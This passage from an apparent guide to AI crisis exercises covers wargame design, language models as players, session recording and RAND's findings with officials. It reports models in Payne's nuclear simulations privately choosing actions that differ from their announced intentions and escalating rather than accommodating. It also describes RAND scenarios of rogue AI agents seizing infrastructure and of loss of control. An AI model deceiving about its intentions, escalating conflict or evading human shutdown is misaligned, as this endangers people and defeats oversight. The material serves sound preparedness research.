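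| Governments react too late | New concerns arrive every turn, but policy actions are limited | Allow governments an extra action |

The last pattern is the one most clearly connected to the game's rules. The designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which means the result isn't evidence that governments are slow. The facilitators also noticed that some government players kept working on misinformation or data rules while companies were already pursuing transformative AI. This is more informative, because the game's rules allowed those players to do something else.

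Other patterns seem to come mainly from the players. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate and nobody had told them to cooperate. This probably reflects what the players, who were mostly Western, believed about China. Players also seem to have chosen not to delay deployment, since the facilitator offered them an alternative. But the offer usually came near the end of the game, when a team could no longer use the extra time and would not have to play through the consequences of the risk it had taken. Organisers could hide the number of turns to see whether any team then chooses to wait.

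Changing one rule between runs would help separate the two explanations. A researcher might randomly assign half the groups to play under the existing victory rule and half under a rule that lets everyone win together. The same facilitator would run every game, because the three who ran Intelligence Rising handled questions such as nationalisation differently. The researcher would also decide in advance what to count, such as treaties that survive to the final turn. If teams broke treaties equally often under both rules, the victory condition would be a poor explanation of why they did so.

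A few games can be enough for a useful comparison if the effect is large. Suppose the researcher runs three games under each rule, and three of the six end with a surviving treaty. If the rule makes no difference, the chance that all three treaties occur under the shared-victory rule is one in 20. With four games under each rule and four surviving treaties, the chance that all four occur under that rule is one in 70. With a single game of each kind, as in the comparison between the American and Chinese governments, it is one in two. Smaller effects would take many more games to detect, and an honest researcher would report mixed results too.

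Organisers often change several things at once to improve the game, as Sentient Futures did when it adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for the animal movement. This is a sensible way to develop a workshop, but it means they can't tell which change made the difference.

Intelligence Rising has nearly run a useful experiment. In 2023, after facilitators noticed that government players often struggled to invent effective regulations, its designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments might regulate advanced AI. If players with the policy tree act earlier, part of the slowness in the original games came from having to invent regulations themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the policy-tree games out of their analysis. Comparing old games with new ones wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because players in the later games also knew more about AI. The designers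 would need to run both versions during the same period.

### Language models as players

Running dozens of games with human players is expensive, which is one reason people are interested in replacing some players with language models. IQT Labs, which also made the HAIWIRE cards, built a system called Snow Globe for this purpose. It can play characters, write injects in response to players' decisions, judge the results of open-ended moves and run entire games without people.

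In April 2025 the CIA and IQT used Snow Globe in a game about an international crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six human players worked with one another and with AI assistants. The players could choose assistants with different dispositions, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician that focused on immediate problems and a Strategist that took a longer view. They used the assistants to understand the scenario, compare options and draft recommendations.

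Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four people replied, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents thought their assistant seemed accurate, but this measures their confidence in it, not its accuracy. Only the most experienced player asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

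An assistant like this would interfere with a test of officials. If it reminds the duty officer to call the data protection officer, the organisers can't tell whether the duty officer would have remembered without it. The assistant should take part only if the agency's staff would have the same assistant in a real crisis.

Brennan and colleagues also argue that a language model's tendency to make things up is useful in a wargame, because the model can supply plausible details about invented countries. That is true for a fictional alliance, but in an exercise about a real ministry, the model could invent a plausible legal power to suspend an AI product, and the group might base its whole response on that power.

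Assigning a model a character also doesn't fully remove its existing tendencies. During testing, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't suit its character, while a larger model did this less. An organiser who cast the small model as a hostile AI might get an unusually reasonable opponent, and officials could leave with too much faith in negotiation.

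Later models have shown the opposite tendency. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

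The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. When threatened, they escalated in response more often than they complied. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines appeared to change the results greatly. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters.

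Payne treats the difference between scenarios with and without deadlines as a natural experiment, but those scenarios also differed in what was at stake. Isolating the effect of a deadline would require running the same crisis with and without one. According to Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), the scenarios were also extreme, often involving a first strike or annihilation, and the models were not the companies' top versions. The results can't be applied directly to real crises.

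Payne separates promises from actions, which would be worth copying in a game with people. Each company in Intelligence Rising could write down what it had told the government about safety, next to the share of research it then devoted to safety. The facilitators have the impression that companies say one thing and do another, and these records would let them count how often that happens.

A comparison with people provides more direct evidence against using models as substitutes. According to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and they didn't properly account for differences between opponents. A newer model might choose more like the experts, but someone would have to compare it with people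 again on the kind of decision the exercise is about.

Even a model that matched the average expert could not replace the officials whom a crisis exercise tests. The benefits agency wants to know whether its own duty officer has the developer's number, and whether the legal department will let the press officer speak. A model can write convincing answers from documents about how agencies work, but those documents wouldn't show that the number on the rota belongs to someone who has left. Officials who take part may also learn something or agree on a new procedure, which they couldn't do if the simulation ran without them.

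AI models are better suited to playing the other roles, such as the adversary, than to playing the officials. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an Arctic wargame for NATO defence attachés, run to explore whether AI could simulate an adversary well enough to help with crisis planning. The institute's reason was that human experts who play the enemy are costly and hard to supply in large numbers. The human players in such a game still make their own decisions, which the organisers can observe even if the simulated opponent is imperfect.

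A model can also help test the script before the exercise. The agency's scenario writer could run the Sunday-morning script 50 times with a model as the duty officer and look for decisions that make the next inject nonsensical. Even one such decision would show that the script needs another branch, but the runs would not measure how often a real officer would switch the chatbot off.

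## Running the session, recording it and acting on the result

The benefits agency now has a tested script and a dozen players, and everyone has set aside half a day. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* advises the planning team to rehearse beforehand and to arrive several hours before the start. Note-takers should attend the rehearsal too. They need to time the shutdown decision from the charity adviser's phone call, and if they don't know this, they may not note the time until the decision has been made.

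### Briefing, ground rules and confidentiality

The same guidance recommends briefing players, evaluators and observers separately, so that no group sits through material it doesn't need. This also keeps the players from hearing what the evaluators will look for.

Ten minutes is usually enough to brief the players. They should learn each person's role, what day it is in the story, whether they may consult their usual documents or phone colleagues outside the room, whether the session is a test, and what happens if a real emergency interrupts. The US guidance asks planners to prepare a way to halt or postpone an exercise. If an agency's whole duty team is playing, someone else should look after the real chatbot.

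Evaluators follow a rule of non-attribution, so the record doesn't tie remarks to named people. Without this rule, few managers would admit that they have never opened the emergency plan. But organisers shouldn't promise full anonymity, because readers need to know which roles have to change what, and in a small agency "the data protection officer" is one identifiable person. A workable rule is that nobody repeats who said what, but the report may describe what each role did. Anyone whom readers could identify should be able to correct factual errors before the report circulates, but not remove a finding. The facilitator should also tell players who will receive the report.

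### Marking exercise messages

On 9 November 1979, a recorded exercise scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response to the simulated attack. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, returned to base.

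A label on the original document may no longer be enough to prevent this. The article describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost in the process, an officer sees three consistent reports and may take them for independent confirmation, although all three come from one invented event. The article is an opinion piece and reports no case in which AI has caused such an error, but an automatic summary could easily omit the label in an ordinary office. For example, the agency's director might receive a summary of the morning's emails that mentions a leaked address but leaves out the word "EXERCISE" from the subject line.

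The organisers can put the word in the first sentence of every message as well as in the heading, and begin and end each phone call with it. Using separate mailboxes for the exercise is safer still. Before the session, a colleague can ask the office's AI assistant to summarise a marked message and check whether the summary keeps the label. The agency should also warn the developer about the exercise, because a player may phone the developer's real emergency line.

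### Keeping one person from deciding for the room

Discussion in an AI exercise often stops once the most senior official, or the one person who understands the model, has spoken. A simple remedy is to have every player write down a decision and a reason before anyone speaks. The facilitator then asks for the answers, starting with the most junior role and ending with the director. If the duty officer has written "leave it on" and the director has written "switch it off", the disagreement is recorded before the duty officer has a reason to hide it.

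A technical player, unlike the briefer, may recommend an option, but should wait until most of the others have spoken. Other players can question the framing of the problem, which doesn't require technical knowledge. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) quotes evidence from Sir Oliver Letwin, a former UK minister, who thought he should have asked himself whether the experts had asked the right questions, and added, "Perhaps only an amateur can do that." The Inquiry found too little challenge to expert advice before the pandemic. In the agency's exercise, a press officer might ask how many claimants write to the chatbot in the affected language, and the players might discover that nobody knows.

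These techniques can spoil a test, however. In a real emergency the director will probably speak first and the others will defer, so a facilitator who suppresses this behaviour won't see how the agency would really decide. It is better to collect the written answers and leave them unread until the group has decided as it normally would. If four of the answers name the correct person to order a shutdown, but the group follows the director and calls somebody else, the agency learns that it had the right information and failed to use it. The script can also put the director on a plane for the second turn, to show whether anyone else is prepared to decide.

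The facilitator should end each turn by asking someone to state aloud what was decided, who will carry it out and when. Groups often drift towards an option without adopting it, and people then leave with different ideas of what they agreed. If the players act earlier than scripted, the US guidance is to note the time and let play continue.

### The closing discussion and backcasting

Emergency planners call the discussion immediately after an exercise a "hotwash". Players talk about what went well and what needs work, clear up misunderstandings and fill in feedback forms. They should probably complete the forms before the discussion, since the director's verdict may influence everyone else's. The facilitators and evaluators then hold their own debrief to compare what they saw.

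In RAND's exercises, the facilitator asks participants at the end of the second turn what they now think of their decisions in the first. Some runs then include backcasting, in which participants work out what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it, or to limit the damage if it was inevitable. The benefits agency could start from Sunday's shutdown and work backwards. On Friday, somebody could have checked that the duty rota named a person with the authority to order the shutdown. A year earlier, the agency could have negotiated a contract requiring the developer to answer at weekends.

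Backcasting suffers from hindsight bias. The players know exactly which failure occurred, so any measure that would have stopped it looks obvious. The facilitator should ask what each proposal would cost, what new trouble it could cause and whether it would help in a different crisis. In two of the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, participants themselves raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed shutdown switches for networked machines such as robots.

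### What to write down

The notes should record decisions and when players made them, information players asked for and couldn't get, disputes over authority, and plans people assumed existed. An invented entry in the agency's log might read, "The charity adviser calls 20 minutes into the session."

| Minutes into session | Note | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Duty officer asks how many claimants have received a wrong address. Nobody knows who can read the chatbot's logs at a weekend. | Information missing |
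| 27 | Head of digital services and contract manager each think the other must order a shutdown. | Authority disputed |
| 31 | Press officer proposes following "the breach plan". Three people agree. None has read it. | Plan assumed |
| 36 | Head of digital services orders the chatbot off, without settling whether he may. | Decision |

The decision took 16 minutes from the call. That figure is useful for comparing sessions run in the same way, but it doesn't predict how long the decision would take on a real Sunday, when the people involved would be at home. The log should therefore record session time and story time separately.

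Note-takers also have to keep their own conclusions separate from what players said. They can record "Nobody has read the plan" as a fact if the facilitator asked everyone, but not if they inferred it from three people looking uncomfortable. They should also note what players leave out, because quotations won't show, for example, that nobody mentioned the claimant whose address leaked for the first half hour of the session.

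### RAND's notes and the American evaluation guides

In RAND's exercises, a dedicated notetaker logs key issues, the capabilities players want and the playbooks they lack, including those that the discussion only implies. Afterwards, analysts who watched the session review the notes, then compare runs of the same scenario to see what recurs. Each key issue suggests something for the government to find out in advance. For example, if players can't choose a response until they know who attacked them, the government may need a faster way to identify attackers.

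The researchers don't have to know beforehand what a good response looks like, which suits exploratory research. But notetakers who listen for missing capabilities will tend to find some, and they have to use their own interpretation to identify needs that participants only imply.

Comparing runs is useful if readers know who took part in each. The third run had eleven analysts, nine of them junior, and one current or former government staff member. In the fourth, all eleven participants were current or former officials. An issue that came up in both runs is probably not specific to analysts or officials, but it may still come from the scenario, which was nearly the same for everyone.

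The US programme instead sets a standard before the exercise. The planning team writes an evaluation guide that lists "capability targets", each with a task, its size and a time limit. For the benefits agency, a target might read: "Within 60 minutes of a credible report of a leak, stop the chatbot from answering claimants in any language." Evaluators compare what happened with what the plans required, then look for the cause of any difference.

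A guide makes evaluators look for the same things, and the agency can use it again next year. It can also make them miss things the planners didn't foresee, so Riecker, in *Managing an Exercise Program*, encourages evaluators to carry a blank sheet of paper as well. Managers shouldn't use the guide to score participants. An older introduction to the programme, on the website of NACCHO, the association of American county and city health officials, describes the guides as "not meant as report cards".

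The benefits agency could use both methods in one session. One evaluator would fill in the guide for the shutdown decision, while a note-taker kept an open log under RAND's three headings.

The analysis should begin with an agreed account of events. The US guidance calls this event reconstruction and leaves causes for a later step. This order makes sense because people who start with a cause tend to remember the events that fit it. At the agency, the evaluators would first establish that two managers each waited for the other. They might then discover a problem that reminding staff to act faster would not fix: the contract allows only the contract manager to request a shutdown, and its drafter assumed the chatbot would run only in office hours.

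### A worked example of coding notes

A report that missing information "often" held up decisions depends on somebody's judgement of each decision. Two observers can test that judgement by coding the same notes, each sorting every decision into a category without consulting the other. In an example with invented numbers, the agency's note-takers record 40 decisions over several sessions, and two observers judge whether missing information blocked each one.

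| | Observer B: blocked | Observer B: not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer A: blocked** | 18 | 4 |
| **Observer A: not blocked** | 4 | 14 |

The observers agree on 32 of the 40 decisions, so their agreement is 0.80. They would agree on some decisions by chance. Each observer chose "blocked" 22 times out of 40, or 0.55 of the time. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would choose "blocked" with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and "not blocked" with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505.

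Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the observers achieved:

(0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.295 ÷ 0.495 ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.60 the category is usable, but the observers still disagree on a fifth of the decisions. The agency can report that both observers saw missing information as the obstacle in 18 of 40 decisions, and that at least one did in 26. It shouldn't report only the 55 per cent that each observer counted, because they chose partly different decisions.

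The sample is also small. A 95 per cent interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85, and even that assumes the decisions are independent, although one usually affects the next within a session. If the next 40 decisions contained three fewer cases of missing information, the agency therefore couldn't claim that the problem had lessened.

The eight disagreements are worth reading one by one. Perhaps Observer A counts information that a colleague in the room had but didn't share, while Observer B counts only information that nobody had. The observers can write a clearer definition and try it on fresh notes. If they settle the eight disagreements by discussion, the report should still give the kappa from before it.

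Kappa can mislead if almost every decision falls into one category. Suppose both observers chose "blocked" for 36 of 40 decisions and disagreed on the other four, with each choosing "blocked" for two of them. They would agree 90 per cent of the time, yet kappa would be slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement. Publishing the whole table lets readers see why kappa is so low. Even a perfect kappa would only show that the two observers interpret the notes in the same way. If a manager asked for more information to put off an unpleasant decision, both observers could take the request at face value, so the evaluators would have to ask the manager about the reason for it.

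### Turning findings into changes

For each problem, the after-action report should state what happened, why, and what difference it made. Under the US guidance, the organisations involved then meet to agree on the findings and corrective actions. They give each action an owner and a deadline, and track it until it is complete.

The guidance gives an example of a good corrective action, in which the fictional Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what when hazardous materials escape. The example has weaknesses. It sets deadlines for planning the seminar and identifying the people to invite, but none for holding it, and it makes no named official responsible. People could also remain confused after attending the seminar, which a repeat exercise would show.

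For the benefits agency, part of the plan might look like this.

| Finding | Change | Owner | Deadline | Repeat exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers each thought the other must order a shutdown | A written order gives one post and a deputy the power | Chief executive | 30 days | An unannounced call to the duty officer on a Sunday |
| Nobody could find out how many claimants were affected | The contract gives the agency access to logs at weekends | Contract manager | 90 days | Staff retrieve a test conversation within an hour |
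| Players relied on a plan they hadn't read | A one-page version goes to everyone on the rota | Data protection officer | 60 days | A short tabletop with people who didn't write it |

The owner needs the power and the money to make the change, so the chief executive, rather than either of the two managers, has to decide which of them is in charge. Someone other than the owner should close the action, and only after the repeat exercise succeeds, however many documents the owner has produced. CISA followed a similar sequence in its AI exercises, using its second tabletop to test a draft playbook.

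### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of the United Kingdom's readiness for pandemic influenza. They came from the devolved nations, the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an outbreak that affected up to half the population. The exercise's report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

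According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a ministerial sub-committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, but the record of the meeting does not mention that conclusion. Its members did agree to consider some useful ideas, including keeping non-essential workers at home and preparing for pandemics with different characteristics. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the following month to carry out the work, left both ideas out of its plan.

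The sub-committee never met again. By August 2017 a senior official was warning that the programme lacked resources, and in April 2018 ministers extended the deadline by a year. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. A progress table from June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete, while the figure for Scotland was eight.

Cygnus therefore had a written list of lessons, a board to oversee the work, a plan and a deadline, which is much of what follow-up is supposed to need. Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the arrangement had reassured him because it had a structure and resources to do the work. But nobody with enough authority seems to have insisted on an explanation when the work stopped. An agency can guard against this by having its chief executive personally review overdue actions and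 by telling people outside the agency the deadlines.

Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that the operation also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could move to the pandemic response. The Inquiry accepted that resources were short but thought the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It also blamed bureaucracy, the loss of knowledge as people changed jobs, and possibly a lack of openness. It thought governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves".

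Secrecy made the exercise less useful to people who hadn't taken part. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, were involved. The Local Government Association obtained the report only in 2020, after another body went to court. Care home providers couldn't learn from it either, although one of its lessons was about the support care homes would have to give if hospitals moved patients into them.

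The Inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises and followed the system the Inquiry now recommends. Nobody can test this, but it is persuasive for matters such as social care, where officials had identified the weakness years earlier. Completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Cygnus dealt only with influenza and began in the seventh week, so participants could not practise stopping the disease early. None of the exercises before Covid-19 tried out mass testing or lockdowns. An organisation can act on every lesson from an exercise and still be unprepared for anything the scenario left out, which is one reason the Inquiry wants outside experts to challenge how exercises are planned.

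It also recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should state which body will take each step.

The government has since held a new exercise, Pegasus, about a virus from a fictional island. Its core days ran from 18 September to 30 October 2025, according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 a government whip told the House of Lords that a further phase on recovery would take place that summer and that early findings would go into the new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on those findings and gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report. That would miss the Inquiry's three-month limit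 by most of a year if the limit is counted from the last core day, but could be close to on time if it is counted from a recovery phase held in the summer.

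## What exercises with government officials have found

The British government ran Exercise Cygnus itself and kept the report from many of the people who needed it. Officials have also taken part in dozens of AI exercises, but their governments have published few results, and most of what the public can read comes from RAND. Rich Girven, who co-wrote several of RAND's reports, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at 13 or 14 players in each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

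According to Girven, the exercises aim to prepare for crises rather than predict them. The capabilities and playbooks that RAND lists as missing are ones that participants asked for. Their requests are weaker evidence of what a government lacks, because participants may not know about an office that already does the job.

### Who attacked Los Angeles

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about rogue AI agents, begins with attacks on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. By the second turn, when players learn that the agents are responsible, the agents have begun to take over factories. Their goals are unknown, and they don't communicate.

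Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The totals in the table are sums of their figures for each run. "Principals" are people who have held the most senior posts.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
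| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials. Eleven of them played in the fourth run, which had no analysts, so the first three runs had only six officials among 39 players. A finding from those three runs alone would mostly reflect what analysts think officials need. Issues that came up in all four runs are better evidence of officials' own concerns.

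Players in every run tried to work out who was behind the attack. Their preferred response and what they would need from China both depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What the United States would want from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | To hold back |
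| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join it |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | To cooperate closely and at once |

A group that mobilised against China in the first turn would have damaged the relationship it needed most in the second, because a government can't easily send forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help secure the world's computer networks. However, the script had the government considering military options against states that seemed to be implicated, so the runs can't show how readily officials would suspect China without that prompt.

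Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that if they were unsure, they would respond more aggressively and take more preventive action, even if it caused disruption. If real officials behaved the same way, they would be most willing to use force when they knew least about the attacker and were therefore most likely to choose the wrong target.

### What was worth doing, whoever was responsible

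Some actions made sense under all three explanations, and players called these "no-regret" options. Players would strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The label applies only to the question of who attacked. Disconnecting a data centre would also cut off any hospital or bank that depended on it, and officials might well regret that if the centre turned out to be clean. The players knew their emergency measures would have large economic and social effects, but they had no estimates of those effects, so they asked for them.

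In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down networked machines on a wide scale. They wanted a way to switch off only the riskiest ones, which would require the government to know what machines were in use, where they were and who could stop them. Many come from foreign manufacturers, so an American official might have to persuade a company abroad to stop them in the middle of the night. Some players thought each machine should have a physical switch, since a machine under an attacker's control may ignore a command sent over the network.

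Participants also had no list of which systems to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list includes water, but they needed to know which waterworks was most at risk and how to take it offline without cutting off a city's water supply.

Once players learned about the AI agents, every group wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area and would also damage uninfected equipment. Every group also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that the people using it would already know each other.

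All four groups made plans that relied on large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. According to Smith and colleagues, players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the usual ways of reaching these partners would be unreliable. Although this point comes from a single run, it undermines nearly everything else the groups wanted to do. An organiser could easily test it by taking away the players' phones at the start of the second turn.

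In the two runs that discussed public messaging, players disagreed about what role the public should play. Some wanted something like civil defence, with people perhaps destroying machines that might become dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery and make the damage worse. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public.

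Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with players who can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. This would be a useful test, because the existing runs show that players who don't know who the attacker is want to find out, but not that knowing would improve their decisions. A group that learned within an hour that AI agents were responsible would still have no way to switch off selected machines.

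### When the government has paid for the problem

The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France provide better evidence about how senior officials think. Each session had fifteen to twenty officials, so between 45 and 60 took part in total. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals use the fictional model FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and then an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safety constraints. Shamir and colleagues say six issues dominated discussion, but they list seven. The table lists these issues with the remedies that seem to fit them best.

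| Issue | Why it was hard | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when the attacks became a national crisis | Criminals were doing more of something they already did | Escalation thresholds agreed in advance |
| Acting against a company the state had funded | Ministers would have to admit a failure and harm a national asset | Conditions in funding and purchasing contracts that require the company to share information |
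| Managing a risk nobody could measure reliably | The only assessment came from the developer | Government experts who can test models themselves |
| Preventing misuse of an open-weight model | Safeguards and monitoring are harder to apply | International arrangements that can start quickly |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | Agencies didn't know which systems were most exposed | Regular reviews of cyberdefences |
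| Using the crisis to improve institutions | Attention and money arrive only once harm has begun | No separate remedy |
| Working with allies | Sharing widely might mean sharing with adversaries | The same international arrangements |

Without a threshold, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Their uncertainty is understandable, because criminals attack hospitals without FlowGPT's help, and no single incident would show that the situation had changed. A government could define the threshold by the harm done, such as five hospitals losing their patient records within a day. Ministers would then meet before anyone had established how much the AI model had contributed. A fixed number can be too rigid, so someone should have the power to call the meeting earlier.

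A threshold would do little about the awkward relationship with FlowGPT's developer. The officials were playing a government that had promoted and funded the company, so they would lose money and credibility by restricting its product. The proposed contract conditions would have to be in place before a crisis. Once attacks begin, the government could still threaten to withdraw its funding, but the threat would be less believable because carrying it out would hurt the government too.

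Officials could judge the company's account of the danger more confidently if they had their own experts. Recent events in Britain suggest that those experts would also need access to the models. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, this reversed a White House ban on British access to leading American models, which Narayan had lobbied against. A country whose AI comes from abroad may therefore have to negotiate with another government before its experts can test it.

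When an open-weight model appears in the second turn, officials' experts can learn more about the danger by downloading the model and testing it without asking anyone. But officials lose their influence over the supplier, and none of the proposed remedies would recall the copies. The reviews of cyberdefences then become more valuable, because agencies that know which hospitals are most exposed can at least protect those first.

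Officials' ideas for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model, FlowGPT, to staging simulated attacks on critical systems. Restricting access would no longer help much once criminals could switch to the rival model. Simulated attacks would still find weaknesses, but probably too late to fix many during the crisis, so the officials wanted these reviews done beforehand.

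They also thought that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. For example, a hospital's IT staff can act on an instruction to disable a particular remote-access program tonight, but not on a minister's warning to the nation about AI-enabled crime. This is the officials' own judgement, and neither hospital staff nor the public were there to receive the messages.

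The officials weighed sharing intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies against sharing it much more widely, including with possible adversaries. Keeping it within a small group protects the sources but leaves other countries' hospitals exposed. Whichever they preferred, the officials found international negotiation too slow for the crisis, so they wanted arrangements that countries could activate at short notice.

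Shamir and colleagues also report that participants saw the crisis as a chance to invest in lasting preparedness while politicians were paying attention. The aftermath of Exercise Cygnus suggests that this chance may be brief. The official board working on its lessons went a year without meeting, even though the government already considered the disease in the exercise a serious threat.

### Claims that officials cannot check

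In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players are unsure what AI can do. American intelligence agencies first report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd and colleagues found in six runs that players had to judge whether China's schedule was realistic and whether the company's claim was true.

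The company in this scenario would benefit if officials believed its claim, while FlowGPT's developer would benefit if they thought the danger was small. A government that relies on companies' own assessments can therefore be misled into spending too much on a technology or reacting too little to its dangers. Independent testing would help with both problems, but it can't settle whether a model is AGI if participants define the term differently.

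Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. They also identified proprietary, sensitive and even classified government data that AI companies might use. A government that followed this advice before checking the company's claim could give secrets to a firm that had exaggerated its achievement.

Players disagreed most deeply about China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Better intelligence might narrow this disagreement but wouldn't remove it, because people can agree on the size of each danger and still disagree about which risk to take.

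In another RAND scenario, about a pandemic, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Across ten exercises, 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists took part. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players' recommendations depended on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats.

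If AI mainly helps people who already know how to make a biological weapon, a government can concentrate on finding and watching those people. If it allows many more people to make one, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. Players debated whether to restrict models or focus on dangerous actors. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and decide what would justify escalation against a state with such a weapon.

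Their highest priority, better biological surveillance and early warning, avoided most of these disputes because it would help to detect an outbreak whether it came from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal. Like the no-regret options in the cyberattack scenario, it appealed to people who disagreed about the cause. It would be less useful against the weapons race in the outbreak scenario, because detecting infections doesn't reveal what a rival state is developing.

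### Jobs, unrest and loss of control

RAND also combined the results of 26 games on loss of control, which drew on five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Business and Civil Society. It looked for the preparations people would want if governments lost technical control of AI while the economy and public trust were also failing.

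RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, but the totals can't simply be added because both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario. The economic report covers games from April 2025 to May 2026, and its other scenario is Economic Crisis. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, and others ran businesses or civil-society groups or studied AI policy.

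In nearly every economic game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also warned that tax revenue could fall just as more people needed support. If a country raises half its revenue from taxes on wages and AI eliminates a tenth of all wages, total revenue falls by 5 per cent unless the government finds a way to tax the profits that AI creates. Players were reasoning from the scenario they had been given, so their agreement isn't evidence that jobs will disappear that quickly.

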